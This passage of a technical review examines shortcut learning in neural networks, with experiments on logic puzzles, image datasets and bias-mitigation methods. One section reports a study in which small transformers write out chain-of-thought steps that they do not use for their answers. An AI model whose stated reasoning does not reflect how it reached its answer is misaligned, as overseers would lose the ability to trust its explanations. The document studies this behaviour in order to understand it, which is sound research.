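| RP and LP | RP and LP | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| RP and LP | LP* | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

At depth 6, the model trained on RP scored 95.5% on RP puzzles but only 57.3% on LP puzzles, not far above chance. The LP puzzles are not too hard for BERT, since the model trained on LP solved 99.0% of them. That model did badly on RP puzzles, and its accuracy had already fallen to 53.0% at depth 2.

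An obvious remedy is to train on both samplers, and the resulting model was accurate on both. Zhang and colleagues therefore altered LP slightly to make puzzles with more alternative proofs, and accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.6% to 55.2%. They concluded that they had no evidence that enriching the training data in this way would ever make the model learn to reason. One mixture of two samplers is weak evidence for such broad pessimism. Later sections revisit their conclusion with a 2026 retest on the same logic problems and experiments on data variety.

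All these figures show only a drop in performance. Forward chaining would have worked on every test, so the drop shows that BERT did not learn it, but not what BERT learned instead.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Zhang and colleagues looked for statistical features, their term for properties of a puzzle that predict its label without any reasoning. The simplest is the number of rules. An extra rule can make a new conclusion provable but can never make a provable one unprovable, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more True answers.

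A tiny puzzle shows the size of the effect. Suppose the only adjectives are kind, tall and rude, the only fact is that Alice is kind, and the query is whether she is rude. There are six possible rules with a single condition. The query is provable if the puzzle contains "if kind, then rude", or if it contains both "if kind, then tall" and "if tall, then rude". Drawing different rules at random gives these chances of a True label:

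| Number of rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the label is True | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% |

The RP dataset has the same tendency. Of the 6,860 puzzles with 38 rules, 49.9% had the label True, compared with 92.7% of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules. Always answering True would therefore give 92.7% accuracy on the puzzles with 80 rules.

Photographers could have weakened the link between cows and grass by taking more pictures of cows on beaches, but the link between the number of rules and the label follows from logic. Zhang and colleagues argue that it will appear in any dataset not deliberately built to avoid it, and they found it under RP, LP and uniform sampling. But the strength of the link at a given number of rules differs between sampling methods, so a model that has learned how much weight to give the rule count under RP will give it the wrong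 weight under LP. This makes the rule count a spurious feature in the wider sense, even though it is linked to the label under all three methods.

Other features work similarly. More facts make a True label more likely. Longer rules make it less likely, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues measure rule length by a "branching factor", the average number of conditions per rule, counting each fact as a rule of length one. Features can also combine, and some combinations may be too complicated for a person to think of, so a complete list isn't possible.

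### Removing one feature

To find out whether BERT used the rule count, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, RP_balance, in which the rule count no longer predicts the label. The simplest method is to delete puzzles with the more common label until True and False are equally frequent at every rule count. This keeps almost all the puzzles with 38 rules, leaving 6,822, but only 339 of the 2,322 with 80 rules, because so few of those are labeled False. A model might then fail on puzzles with many rules simply because it had seen too few of them.

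They therefore also required the dataset to keep RP's size and its mix of rule counts. To meet both conditions, they generated 5.6 million puzzles, ten times the size of RP, and discarded most of them. Generating the puzzles took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. Even then, they balanced the labels only for puzzles with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of RP. Balancing them up to 110 rules would have needed more than a hundred times the original data.

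This is subsampling from an enlarged pool. The final dataset is no smaller than the original, so a change in size cannot explain any change in accuracy.

The results at depth 6 were as follows.

| Training data | Tested on RP | Tested on RP_balance | Tested on LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| RP_balance | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model lost 7 points when the rule count stopped predicting the label. Zhang and colleagues attribute this loss to the model's use of the rule count, because the puzzles in RP_balance come from the same sampler. This is evidence that the model relied on a particular pattern, which the comparison between RP and LP could not provide. The loss probably overstates that reliance slightly, because RP_balance contains more cases like False puzzles with very many rules, which may be harder for any model. The model trained on RP_balance also scored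 2.6 points lower there than on RP, even though the rule count was much less useful for predicting labels in its training data. If that difference reflects difficulty, reliance on the rule count accounts for closer to 5 points than 7.

Training on RP_balance also raised accuracy on LP from 57.3% to 68.1%, so removing a single feature recovered about 11 of the 38 points lost. The 2023 version of *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* reports that T5, another language model, failed on the other distributions as BERT did, and also did better on them after training on data without the rule-count feature.

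The other 27 points are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the many statistical features that remain, which is plausible because the rule count was only the easiest feature to notice, but their experiment tested no others. The model could also have learned a faulty approximation of forward chaining that works for proofs typical of RP and fails on those typical of LP. A list of simple statistics might never capture this error.

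### Removing several features at once

The natural next step would be to balance the rule count, the number of facts and the branching factor together. Zhang and colleagues showed why this quickly becomes unaffordable. Take all the puzzles that share some combination of features, and let $q$ be the fraction with the more common label. To balance them, one can keep only as many common-label puzzles as there are rare-label ones, which leaves a fraction $2(1-q)$ of the group. Restoring the group to its original size then requires generating

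$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-q)}$$

times as much data. Each additional feature narrows the group to puzzles that look even more alike, and the remaining puzzles agree more strongly on the label.

| Puzzles in the group | Share labelled True | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65–2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

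The share of True labels rises by only 1.6 points between the last two rows, but False labels become almost three times rarer, and the amount of data needed depends on how rare they are. The figures are lower limits for the whole dataset, since other combinations can be more lopsided than this one.

This argument applies only to the remedy of drawing puzzles at random and discarding most of them. It does not prove that a balanced dataset is impossible. A generator that built the rare cases directly would avoid much of the waste, but its designer would still have to know which features to balance, and the generator could introduce patterns of its own.

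### Planting the pattern deliberately

Zhang and colleagues found the number-of-rules pattern in their data, while later studies planted patterns so that experimenters could control their strength. Kirk (2026), in *Statistical Bias Leads to Overestimated OOD Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, added statistical biases to several algorithmic tasks, varied them systematically, and trained sequence-to-sequence transformers on the tasks. The biases affected performance on out-of-distribution data and made the models appear to generalise better than they did. A withdrawn preprint by Mitros (2024), *Generalization vs. Memorization in the Presence of Statistical Biases in Transformers*, has an almost identical abstract, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

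Researchers may overestimate out-of-distribution generalisation if the test set still contains the planted bias, even when it differs from the training set in other respects, such as sequence length. A model can score well on such a test by using the bias, and this apparent success disappears once researchers remove the bias from the test.

Kirk concludes that the models rely heavily on the planted correlations, based on their performance on tasks that include them. Good performance on a biased task is weak evidence of this reliance by itself, because a model that had learned the correct rule would also do well. Reliance is clearest on inputs where the pattern and the correct rule give different answers.

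Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, tested exactly such inputs. They built three small tasks with yes-or-no answers:

| Task | Correct rule | Planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | $a + b$ is at least 10 | $a$ is at least 5 |
| Financial compliance | Margin is at least 5 and debt is below 5 | Revenue is at least 5 |
| Causal direction | $x$ is at least 5 and $z$ is below 3 | Correlation is at least 5 |

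Each task had 2,000 training examples, of which 70% followed the shortcut and 30% the correct rule. The network was a transformer with about 3.2 million parameters. The "perturbed" test contained only cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as 7 + 1, because the first number is at least 5 but the sum is below 10.

After ordinary training, the network answered 3.2% of the perturbed arithmetic cases correctly. There were only two possible answers, so it gave the shortcut's answer in the other 96.8%. Accuracy this far below chance shows that the network relied on the planted pattern and didn't just become less accurate. The other two tasks provide weaker evidence of the same reliance, with perturbed accuracies of 28.6% and 26.4%.

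The comparison with the "clean" test is less reliable. Cao and colleagues describe the clean cases as those where the shortcut gives the correct answer. A network that follows the shortcut almost always should score close to 100% on such cases, but it scored 77.6% on the arithmetic ones. That figure looks more like accuracy on an unfiltered test. For instance, if both numbers are digits from 0 to 9, the shortcut gives the correct answer for 75 of the 100 possible pairs, so the shortcut alone would score 75%. The 3.2% result does not depend on how one interprets the clean score.

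The shortcut that training produced here is also less surprising than it first appears, because the description of the data implies that the shortcut determined the label itself in 70% of the training examples. Where the two rules disagree, then, most training labels support the shortcut, and a learner that predicted those labels as well as possible would choose it. Colored MNIST is similar, since colour predicted its noisy labels better than the digit did. In the cow photographs and SimpleLogic, by contrast, the correct rule fits every training example. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network follows a pattern when doing so improves its predictions of the training labels, but not that it prefers patterns to an equally accurate rule.

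Cao and colleagues compared ordinary training with eleven alternatives. The table shows average accuracy over the three tasks for some of the methods, including their own, SART.

| Method | How it works | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimises the average loss | 68.8 | 19.4 |
| Just Train Twice | Gives more weight to examples that the model gets wrong | 67.9 | 19.0 |
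| Invariant risk minimisation | Seeks a rule that holds across several training environments | 73.3 | 34.4 |
| Group DRO | Minimises the worst group's loss, using labels that mark the shortcut examples | 73.5 | 36.0 |
| Influence filtering | Deletes examples that it estimates to be harmful | 76.0 | 47.7 |
| Data filtering | Deletes examples on which the model soon becomes very confident | 74.7 | 54.6 |
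| SART | Reduces or alters the influence of suspected shortcut examples | 92.5 | 87.9 |

Most established methods had less than 50% accuracy on perturbed cases, even Group DRO, which was given information about the shortcut that a practitioner would often lack. The two methods that delete examples did better on average, but influence filtering was inconsistent. Its accuracy on perturbed cases was 69.2% in the causal task but 23.6% in the financial task, lower than the 28.6% from ordinary training.

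SART flags examples as suspect partly by comparing the change each would make to the network with the change a separate validation set would make. All 500 validation examples follow the correct rule, so SART guides training with clean examples that ordinary training never uses. Part of its advantage may come from this extra information.

### When the middle step is unnecessary

A pattern in the data can also make part of a calculation unnecessary. Many language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. If the answer is predictable without those steps, the model may write them but not use them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this with small transformers trained on two million arithmetic problems. One example is

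$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\to\; 18 - 19 \;\to\; 96.$$

The arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that numbers wrap round after 96, so −1 becomes 96.

The network can get the final answer from the middle expression or directly from the original one. To see which it used, Wang and colleagues replaced the 18 in the middle expression with a random number. If the final answer changes accordingly, the network is using the middle step, and if the answer stays the same, it is skipping that step. This test can show which expression the network relies on even when every answer is correct.

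They also corrupted some of the training data. In one experiment, they put a random wrong number in 1% of the original expressions and 10% of the middle expressions but kept the final answers correct. The network first calculated from the middle expression, which gave about 90% accuracy. With further training it switched to the original expression, which gave about 99%. Between these two stages, it spread its prediction almost evenly over all possible answers whenever the two expressions disagreed.

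Without any corruption, both routes predict the answer perfectly, and the network used the middle step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, since the middle expression requires one operation and the original requires two. When the original expression was longer, networks kept using the middle step at higher levels of corruption, which supports this explanation. The same bias toward simple rules that leads to shortcuts in photographs therefore favoured the intended route here.

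For the experiment on shortcuts, Wang and colleagues changed the modulus to 38 and the problems to the form

$$(a \pm b) \times c \;\to\; d \times c \;\to\; \text{answer}.$$

They treated $c$ = 0, 2 or 19 as a shortcut, reasoning that the answer is then likely to be 0. For $c = 0$, the answer is always 0. For $c = 19$, it depends only on whether $d$ is even (0) or odd (19). For $c = 2$, the shortcut is very weak, because the answer is 0 for just 2 of the 38 possible values of $d$.

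On problems with these values of $c$, altering the middle step had less effect on the network's predictions than on problems in general. The network also gave the right final answer more often after writing a wrong middle step. Wang and colleagues interpret both findings as a stronger tendency to skip the middle step when a shortcut is available. (Their main text describes a third measure, the share of answers that stay the same after the alteration, as lower for shortcut problems. That would imply the opposite, but it conflicts with their own definition and with the other two measures.)

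However, the arithmetic would produce this difference even in a network that always used the middle step. If $c = 0$, then $d \times 0$ is 0 for every $d$, so replacing $d$ cannot change the answer. If $c = 19$, a random replacement leaves the answer unchanged half the time. Such a network would keep its answer after about 52% of replacements when the three shortcut values are weighted equally, compared with about 8% over all values of $c$. For the same reason, a wrong middle step often still leads to the right answer. The comparison would be informative only if the network kept its answer more often than these baseline rates. As it stands, the experiment measures no drop in accuracy and does not establish that the network relies on the shortcut. The corruption experiment with modulus 97 avoids this problem because a different number in the middle step always leads to a different correct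 answer.

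## Does the failure go away when the pattern is removed from the data?

If a skewed pattern causes the collapse, training on data without the pattern should prevent it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the pattern in the number of rules from SimpleLogic data, BERT recovered only part of its lost accuracy. Balancing several features by discarding puzzles would have been impractical. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) instead edited each puzzle to change its answer and little else.

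### Near-identical puzzles with opposite answers

Suppose Alice is kind, the rules are "if kind, then tall" and "if tall, then rude", and the query is whether she is rude. The answer is True. Replacing "if kind, then tall" with "if loud, then tall" makes it False, but the puzzle still has one fact and two rules. A model that only counts facts and rules gives both versions the same answer, so it gets one wrong. Researchers call the edited version a counterfactual.

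Vompa and Tammet wrote a program that makes such a partner for each training puzzle. To turn True into False, it removes rules or facts one at a time until the query can no longer be proved, and usually replaces each with a similar one that doesn't help prove the query. To turn False into True, it adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion. The table shows how strongly some features correlate with a True label in puzzles from RP, one of Zhang and colleagues' two samplers. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship.

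| Feature | Original puzzles | Edited partners | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.070 | 0.030 |
| Times the query appears | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |

The correlation for the number of rules almost disappears. About a quarter of the original correlation remains for the number of rules that conclude the query, so the pattern is not fully removed.

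The pairs also make shortcuts expensive in terms of the norm, the measure of weight size that explained geometric skew. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference between the two puzzles' surface features. For a linear classifier's outputs on the pair to differ by at least $\epsilon$, its weights must satisfy

$$\|w\| \ge \frac{\epsilon}{\|\Delta\phi\|}.$$

If the features differ by 0.1 and the outputs must differ by 1, the norm of the weights has to be at least 10. Training usually discourages weights that large. But this argument applies only to linear classifiers. Vompa and Tammet point out that a transformer might learn to recognise edited puzzles and apply one rule of thumb to them and another to the originals.

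### Sixteen configurations

They trained eight-layer transformers on RP puzzles with up to 30 adjectives and a reasoning depth of up to 6. The main test used puzzles from LP, the other sampler. Four components could each be present or absent, which gives 16 configurations:

- **Counterfactual pairs**, as above.
- **Joint training** on direct answers and written-out steps.
- **Two-way attention**, which lets each position in the puzzle draw on later positions as well as earlier ones.
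- **Feed-forward blocks**, a standard part of transformers that processes each position separately.

Joint training teaches a network to write out the steps of forward chaining, in addition to training it on puzzles and their labels to give direct answers. The network cannot see either output while producing the other, so it cannot copy between them. Both use the same weights, however, so learning the steps can change how the network computes a direct answer. The table gives the accuracy of direct answers before and after adding the pairs.

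| Joint training | Other components | LP accuracy | RP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 56.8 → 58.2 | 87.9 → 55.7 |
| No | Two-way attention | 56.8 → 65.6 | 89.2 → 83.3 |
| No | Feed-forward blocks | 56.8 → 54.2 | 87.6 → 53.9 |
| No | Both | 62.3 → 52.4 | 91.8 → 53.6 |
| Yes | None | 66.3 → 77.7 | 92.6 → 93.0 |
| Yes | Two-way attention | 81.0 → 85.7 | 98.4 → 98.4 |
| Yes | Feed-forward blocks | 64.1 → 71.2 | 91.2 → 88.9 |
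| Yes | Both | 81.4 → 86.7 | 98.7 → 98.6 |

With joint training, adding the pairs raised LP accuracy by 7.1 ± 3.0 points (± standard deviation across configurations). Without joint training, adding them changed it by −0.6 ± 7.8 points. Joint training itself raised LP accuracy by 18.9 ± 8.4 points. Its average gain was still 15 points in the configurations without pairs, where the number of rules predicted the label just as well as before. A better training signal therefore raised LP accuracy more than removing the pattern did.

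Adding a partner for each puzzle doubles the training set, which could itself raise accuracy. To check this, Vompa and Tammet halved the number of original puzzles before adding partners. With joint training and two-way attention, LP accuracy averaged over three runs was 76.9% without pairs, 85.1% with pairs at the same total size, and 85.2% with pairs at double the size. The extra examples therefore do not explain the gain. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because accuracy without pairs had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across runs.

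### Why removal failed without the written steps

In three of the four configurations without joint training, adding the pairs reduced RP accuracy to between 53% and 56%, close to guessing, which means these networks had stopped learning the task. In the simplest configuration, the OOD drop had been 31 points. Adding the pairs eliminated it, and the network did slightly better on LP than on RP, but LP accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. A smaller drop is therefore evidence that the failure has been fixed only if accuracy on the perturbed test also rises.

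Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network which can reduce its loss only through spurious correlations has no usable learning signal once those correlations are removed. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a small example of a dataset without such correlations. Each example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when the inputs differ. The two inputs together determine the label, but neither predicts it alone, because each input value appears equally often with both labels. When gradient descent starts on a linear model, the gradients from the four examples therefore cancel for each weight.

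The edited puzzles have a milder form of this difficulty. Forward chaining still labels every puzzle correctly, but the partial clues that would have gotten the network to start learning are much weaker.

The explanation is plausible, but the missing signal is not a lack of information or simply a lack of capacity. Eight-layer networks learned from the same pairs when they also practised the written steps. Even without those steps, the network with two-way attention reached 83.3% on RP and gained 8.8 points on LP. Results also varied widely between runs. In a separate experiment, four-layer networks with pairs but no joint training averaged 71.7% on RP puzzles of depth 2, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points over three runs. With joint training, the average was 92.1% and the standard deviation was 1.0 points. Training without the steps seems to find a good rule in some runs and stall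 in others. The comparison of 16 configurations includes only one run of each, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

### What more layers achieved

Vompa and Tammet then trained deeper networks with pairs, joint training and two-way attention, still using only puzzles of depth 6 or less. The table shows the networks' LP accuracy on puzzles with up to 30 adjectives.

| Layers | Direct answers, depth 0–6 | Direct answers, depth 7–12 | Written-out steps, depth 7–12 |
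|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

The collapse from RP to LP disappeared within the trained depth. Zhang and colleagues had doubted that richer training data would ever make a model learn to reason on these puzzles, and this result suggests that doubt was too strong. However, these networks had easier conditions than BERT. They saw worked steps during training, and their input marked each symbol as a fact, condition, conclusion or query, whereas BERT was given English sentences.

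The result also does not show how much of the success came from removing the pattern. Every network in the table was trained on the counterfactual pairs, and Vompa and Tammet report no equally deep network with joint training but without the pairs. When they kept the pairs but removed joint training, LP accuracy was 65.6% with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32, so adding layers did not help.

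Direct answers remained unreliable on puzzles deeper than those in training. On LP puzzles of depth 7 to 12 with up to 60 adjectives, even the 128-layer network scored 78.0%. The change of sampler cannot fully explain this, because the eight-layer network's accuracy on RP itself fell from 98.4% to 72.9% at these depths. Too few layers may explain part of the failure, since a network that performs one reasoning step per layer cannot perform 12 steps in eight layers. But the 16-layer network scored only 60.3% on the deeper LP puzzles. Training apparently did not produce a procedure that works reliably on puzzles deeper than those it covered.

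### Removing one of several patterns

Photographs can contain several shortcuts at once. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a dataset called UrbanCars. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. Urban cars usually appear in city scenes beside objects like fire hydrants, and country cars in rural scenes beside objects like cows. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both conflict with the label in only 0.25%.

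They tried several methods that use labels for the object but not for the background. Here, subsampling and Group DRO use the object labels to define the groups, and domain-independent training uses a separate output layer for each kind of object. The table shows the drop from in-distribution accuracy in percentage points. Negative numbers mean accuracy was higher than in-distribution.

| Training | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
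|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Subsampling | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Group DRO | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Domain-independent | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |

All three methods nearly eliminated the drop caused by a conflicting object but at least doubled the drop caused by a conflicting background. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole. Subsampling leaves only about a tenth of the images, which could partly explain why the background drop grew. The other two methods use every image, so a smaller dataset cannot be the whole cause.

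Reducing a network's reliance on one spurious pattern also increased its reliance on another in tests on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. Many of ImageNet's training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learn to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a watermark to every test image cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the output layer on images with altered textures made the network rely less on texture but more on the watermark.

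Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen in a simplified linear model. Each feature has a strength $s$, and the classifier is correct when

$$s_{core} + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflicting}} s_j > 0,$$

where the sums cover only the shortcuts that remain in the training data. Suppose the car's shape has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 2. The left-hand side then takes these values:

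| Test image | Nothing removed | Object shortcut removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only background conflicts | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Only object conflicts | 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Both conflict | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |

Before the removal, a fire plug helped the classifier recognise an urban car on a country road. Without that help, the classifier gets the car wrong, although the strength of the background is still 3. The background decides more cases only because the fire plug no longer offsets it. The worst case improves from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this model removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy.

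The UrbanCars results fit this account well. If a network no longer uses the object, its accuracy on a conflicting background should drop by the same amount whichever object is present. The two drops are almost equal after subsampling (60.2 and 62.4) and after domain-independent training (36.1 and 35.8). All four lie between the original drops of 15.4 and 68.8, so the networks need not have put more weight on the background than before.

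Alavi also tested the prediction on bird photographs that contained two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Replacing the training backgrounds so that they no longer predicted the bird lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the bird. But it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, and removing both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%.

Models can also switch from a known pattern to a hidden one in text and number tasks. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two cues in each of six tasks, then trained BERT with methods that counteract only one of them. The hardest number task asks whether the first five numbers in either of two sequences add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13. After ordinary training, the model's answers matched the known cue 98% of the time and the hidden cue 69% of the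 time, where 50% would mean no influence. When the researchers gave less weight to examples containing the known cue, the figures were 50% and 99.5%, so the method would have looked completely successful to anyone measuring only the known cue. On examples with neither cue, the model was guessing both before and after the change.

### What a removal experiment can prove

If accuracy on the perturbed test rises after the pattern is removed, the pattern contributed to the failure, provided that the removal changed nothing else important. Often it does change something else. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a network of points. Transformers trained on simple random networks did badly when the search had to look many steps ahead, while those trained on networks designed to make shortcuts useless had nearly perfect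 accuracy on all the test sets. But the simple networks also contained very few long searches, so the improvement may have come partly from more practice on them.

Removing a pattern can also shrink the dataset. *When More is Less* (2023) combined medical data from two hospitals with different rates of a disease, so the hospital predicted the diagnosis. Deleting examples to balance the rates often helped, but it lowered worst-group accuracy in 27% of tasks. With dataset size held fixed, that figure fell to 16%, so some of the drops were due to having less data rather than to balancing.

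Edits that remove a pattern can also introduce wrong labels. In the bird experiment, Alavi deliberately replaced some birds with the other kind but kept the old label. When only the background shortcut had been removed, making 5% of the edits faulty in this way cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The wrong labels trained the network to rely less on the bird and more on the watermark. A logic puzzle avoids this risk because a program can recompute the answer after every edit.

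Removing a pattern may not fix the failure even if the pattern caused it. The model may start relying on another pattern, as with the hidden cue, or it may be unable to learn the task from the remaining data. To separate these explanations, Ravichander and colleagues repeated their experiment with only one planted cue. Giving less weight to examples containing the cue almost eliminated its influence in all six tasks. In the easiest number task, comparing the first numbers of two sequences, accuracy on examples without the cue rose from 86.7% to 95.5%. In the divisibility task it stayed at 50%, because the model was unable to do the task and the cue had been hiding this.

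Such an inability can come from too little capacity or too weak a training signal, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them. Changing one while keeping the other fixed is more informative. Joint training enabled eight-layer networks to succeed on the logic puzzles, which suggests that the signal had been too weak. In the path-finding task, training became less likely to succeed as the graphs grew, even though examples were effectively unlimited. Larger transformers did not learn the task more reliably, so too few parameters alone is an unlikely explanation there too.

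An experimenter cannot realistically remove every possible pattern. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the word pairs and then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the word pairs too would remove that shortcut, but longer combinations could still mislead the model in the same way. Once combinations as long as the longest text are balanced, nothing in the text predicts the label, not even its meaning. The experimenter therefore has to decide which patterns count as spurious before removing them, and the result can only be evidence about those patterns.

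## Can skewed data leave a model sound, and can a model fail without skewed data?

A model trained on skewed data does not always fail. In the four-point example of cows and camels, the max-margin classifier ignored the background at every skew below 1. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) uses a similarly small example to separate three things that are easy to confuse: a correlation in the training data, a classifier that gives the correlated feature some weight, and a classifier that makes errors on the test.

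Li's linear classifier takes two inputs, a core feature and a shortcut, each +1 or −1. Training minimises a standard loss plus a penalty on large weights. For a cow, the output is $w_{core} + w_{sp}$ on grass and $w_{core} - w_{sp}$ on sand. The squared norm of the weights is half the sum of the squares of these two outputs, so training can fit each output separately. Both are positive as long as the minority group is not empty. With *p* = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.05 times the squared norm, the weights are about 1.36 and 0.69, so the output is 2.05 for a cow on grass and 0.67 on sand. The classifier uses the background and is less confident when the background is misleading, but it labels every photograph correctly, even if the test data reverses the correlation.

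The result changes when the core feature is unreliable. In one of Li's settings, the core feature matches the label 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90% of the time. The classifier uses only the shortcut, as Li proves it does whenever the shortcut is the more reliable feature in training. It scores 85% on a test set where the shortcut matches 85% of the labels, which is better than the core feature would have done, but only 35% where the shortcut matches 35%. The training data are the same in both cases, so inspecting them can't show whether the model will fail.

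### Crowding out

*Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training* (Zhang, Zhang and Fang, 2026) describes a case in which ordinary training removes a spurious cue. The data come from a causal chain, and the spurious cue is an effect of the outcome, not a cause. For example, ice on a road causes a crash, and the crash brings a tow truck. Ice and tow trucks both predict crashes, but tow trucks are misleading if the test includes some parked at a garage. When the correlations of the causal features are strong enough, gradient descent converges to a predictor that relies almost entirely on the causes.

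They prove this for a simplified transformer under what they call the dominant-coordinate condition, in which one causal direction in the data dominates the others. The weights along that direction grow quickly while the rest stay small. Attention then shifts from the effects to the causal part of the input, which suppresses the spurious cue. They observed the same process in simulations and in real vision and language tasks.

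This is good evidence that a spurious correlation is not enough to make a model fail, but it covers only data in which the causes provide the strong signal. It fits Deng and colleagues' analysis of a small convolutional network, which quickly learned a core feature stronger than the spurious one despite the imbalance.

A strong shortcut can crowd out the core feature in the same way. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) add a shortcut to a task like Schwartz and Stanovsky's, where the label depends on whether two inputs differ and neither predicts it alone. The shortcut is a third input that agrees with the label in most examples, and the remaining inputs are random. They train a two-layer network with stochastic gradient descent, using new examples at every step.

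The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially from the start, while the weights for the correct rule begin far behind. Once the network gives confident, correct answers on the majority group, the weights for the correct rule almost stop growing because little error remains to reduce, as in the analysis by Yang and colleagues. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the minority share is small enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn the correct rule without the shortcut.

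With a larger minority, the shortcut's weight eventually stops growing. In simulations it then shrank, and several neurons picked up the correct rule around step 500. When the minority was large enough, the network classified both groups perfectly, although some neurons still responded to the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no proof of this for a whole network, but they analyse an idealised version with one neuron. If $\lambda$ is the minority share, the weight for the correct rule grows exponentially at the rate

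$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The table shows how long this weight takes to overtake the shortcut's weight if it starts at 0.001. Time is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size (the learning rate).

| Minority share | Growth rate $R$ | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

In this idealised case, a moderate skew only delays when the network learns the correct rule. With an extreme skew, the delay may be longer than anyone would train the network.

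### The same data with a larger learning rate

The learning rate can also change which feature a network relies on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, higher rates made networks rely less on spurious features, although the training data stayed the same. The datasets included coloured digits with a 2.5% minority, digits paired with photographs, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The effect appeared in several kinds of network, including a transformer. Nearly all the networks trained until they fitted every training example, so stopping the low-rate networks too early does not explain the effect.

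In the proposed explanation, a network that follows the shortcut early in training gets majority examples right and minority examples wrong. A high learning rate makes its weights grow quickly, which increases the size of its outputs and therefore its confidence. As its confidence rises, the loss on correct answers shrinks towards zero, while the loss on wrong answers keeps growing.

Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the examples and the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the output in the direction of the right answer. If $m$ is 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, the minority contributes 32% of the total loss. If the outputs are five times larger, it contributes 99%. The next training steps then depend almost entirely on the minority, as if someone had given those examples more weight.

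Across datasets, the networks with the highest share of training loss from the minority also tended to do best when the spurious feature was uninformative. This supports the explanation but does not prove that the loss share caused the improvement. In practice, the rate can only be raised so far before training becomes unstable.

### Feature strength

Even a skew of 1 does not determine which feature a classifier will follow. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a language model (continues its training on new examples) to separate Spanish code from English prose. Language and type of text both predict the label perfectly. After this training, Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, classifies Spanish prose and English code by language. That is a failure if the engineer wanted a code detector, but not if they wanted a language detector.

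Repeating this contest with pairs drawn from 37 features of text gives a ranking much like chess ratings. Each feature $A$ has a strength $s_A$, and

$$D(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B,$$

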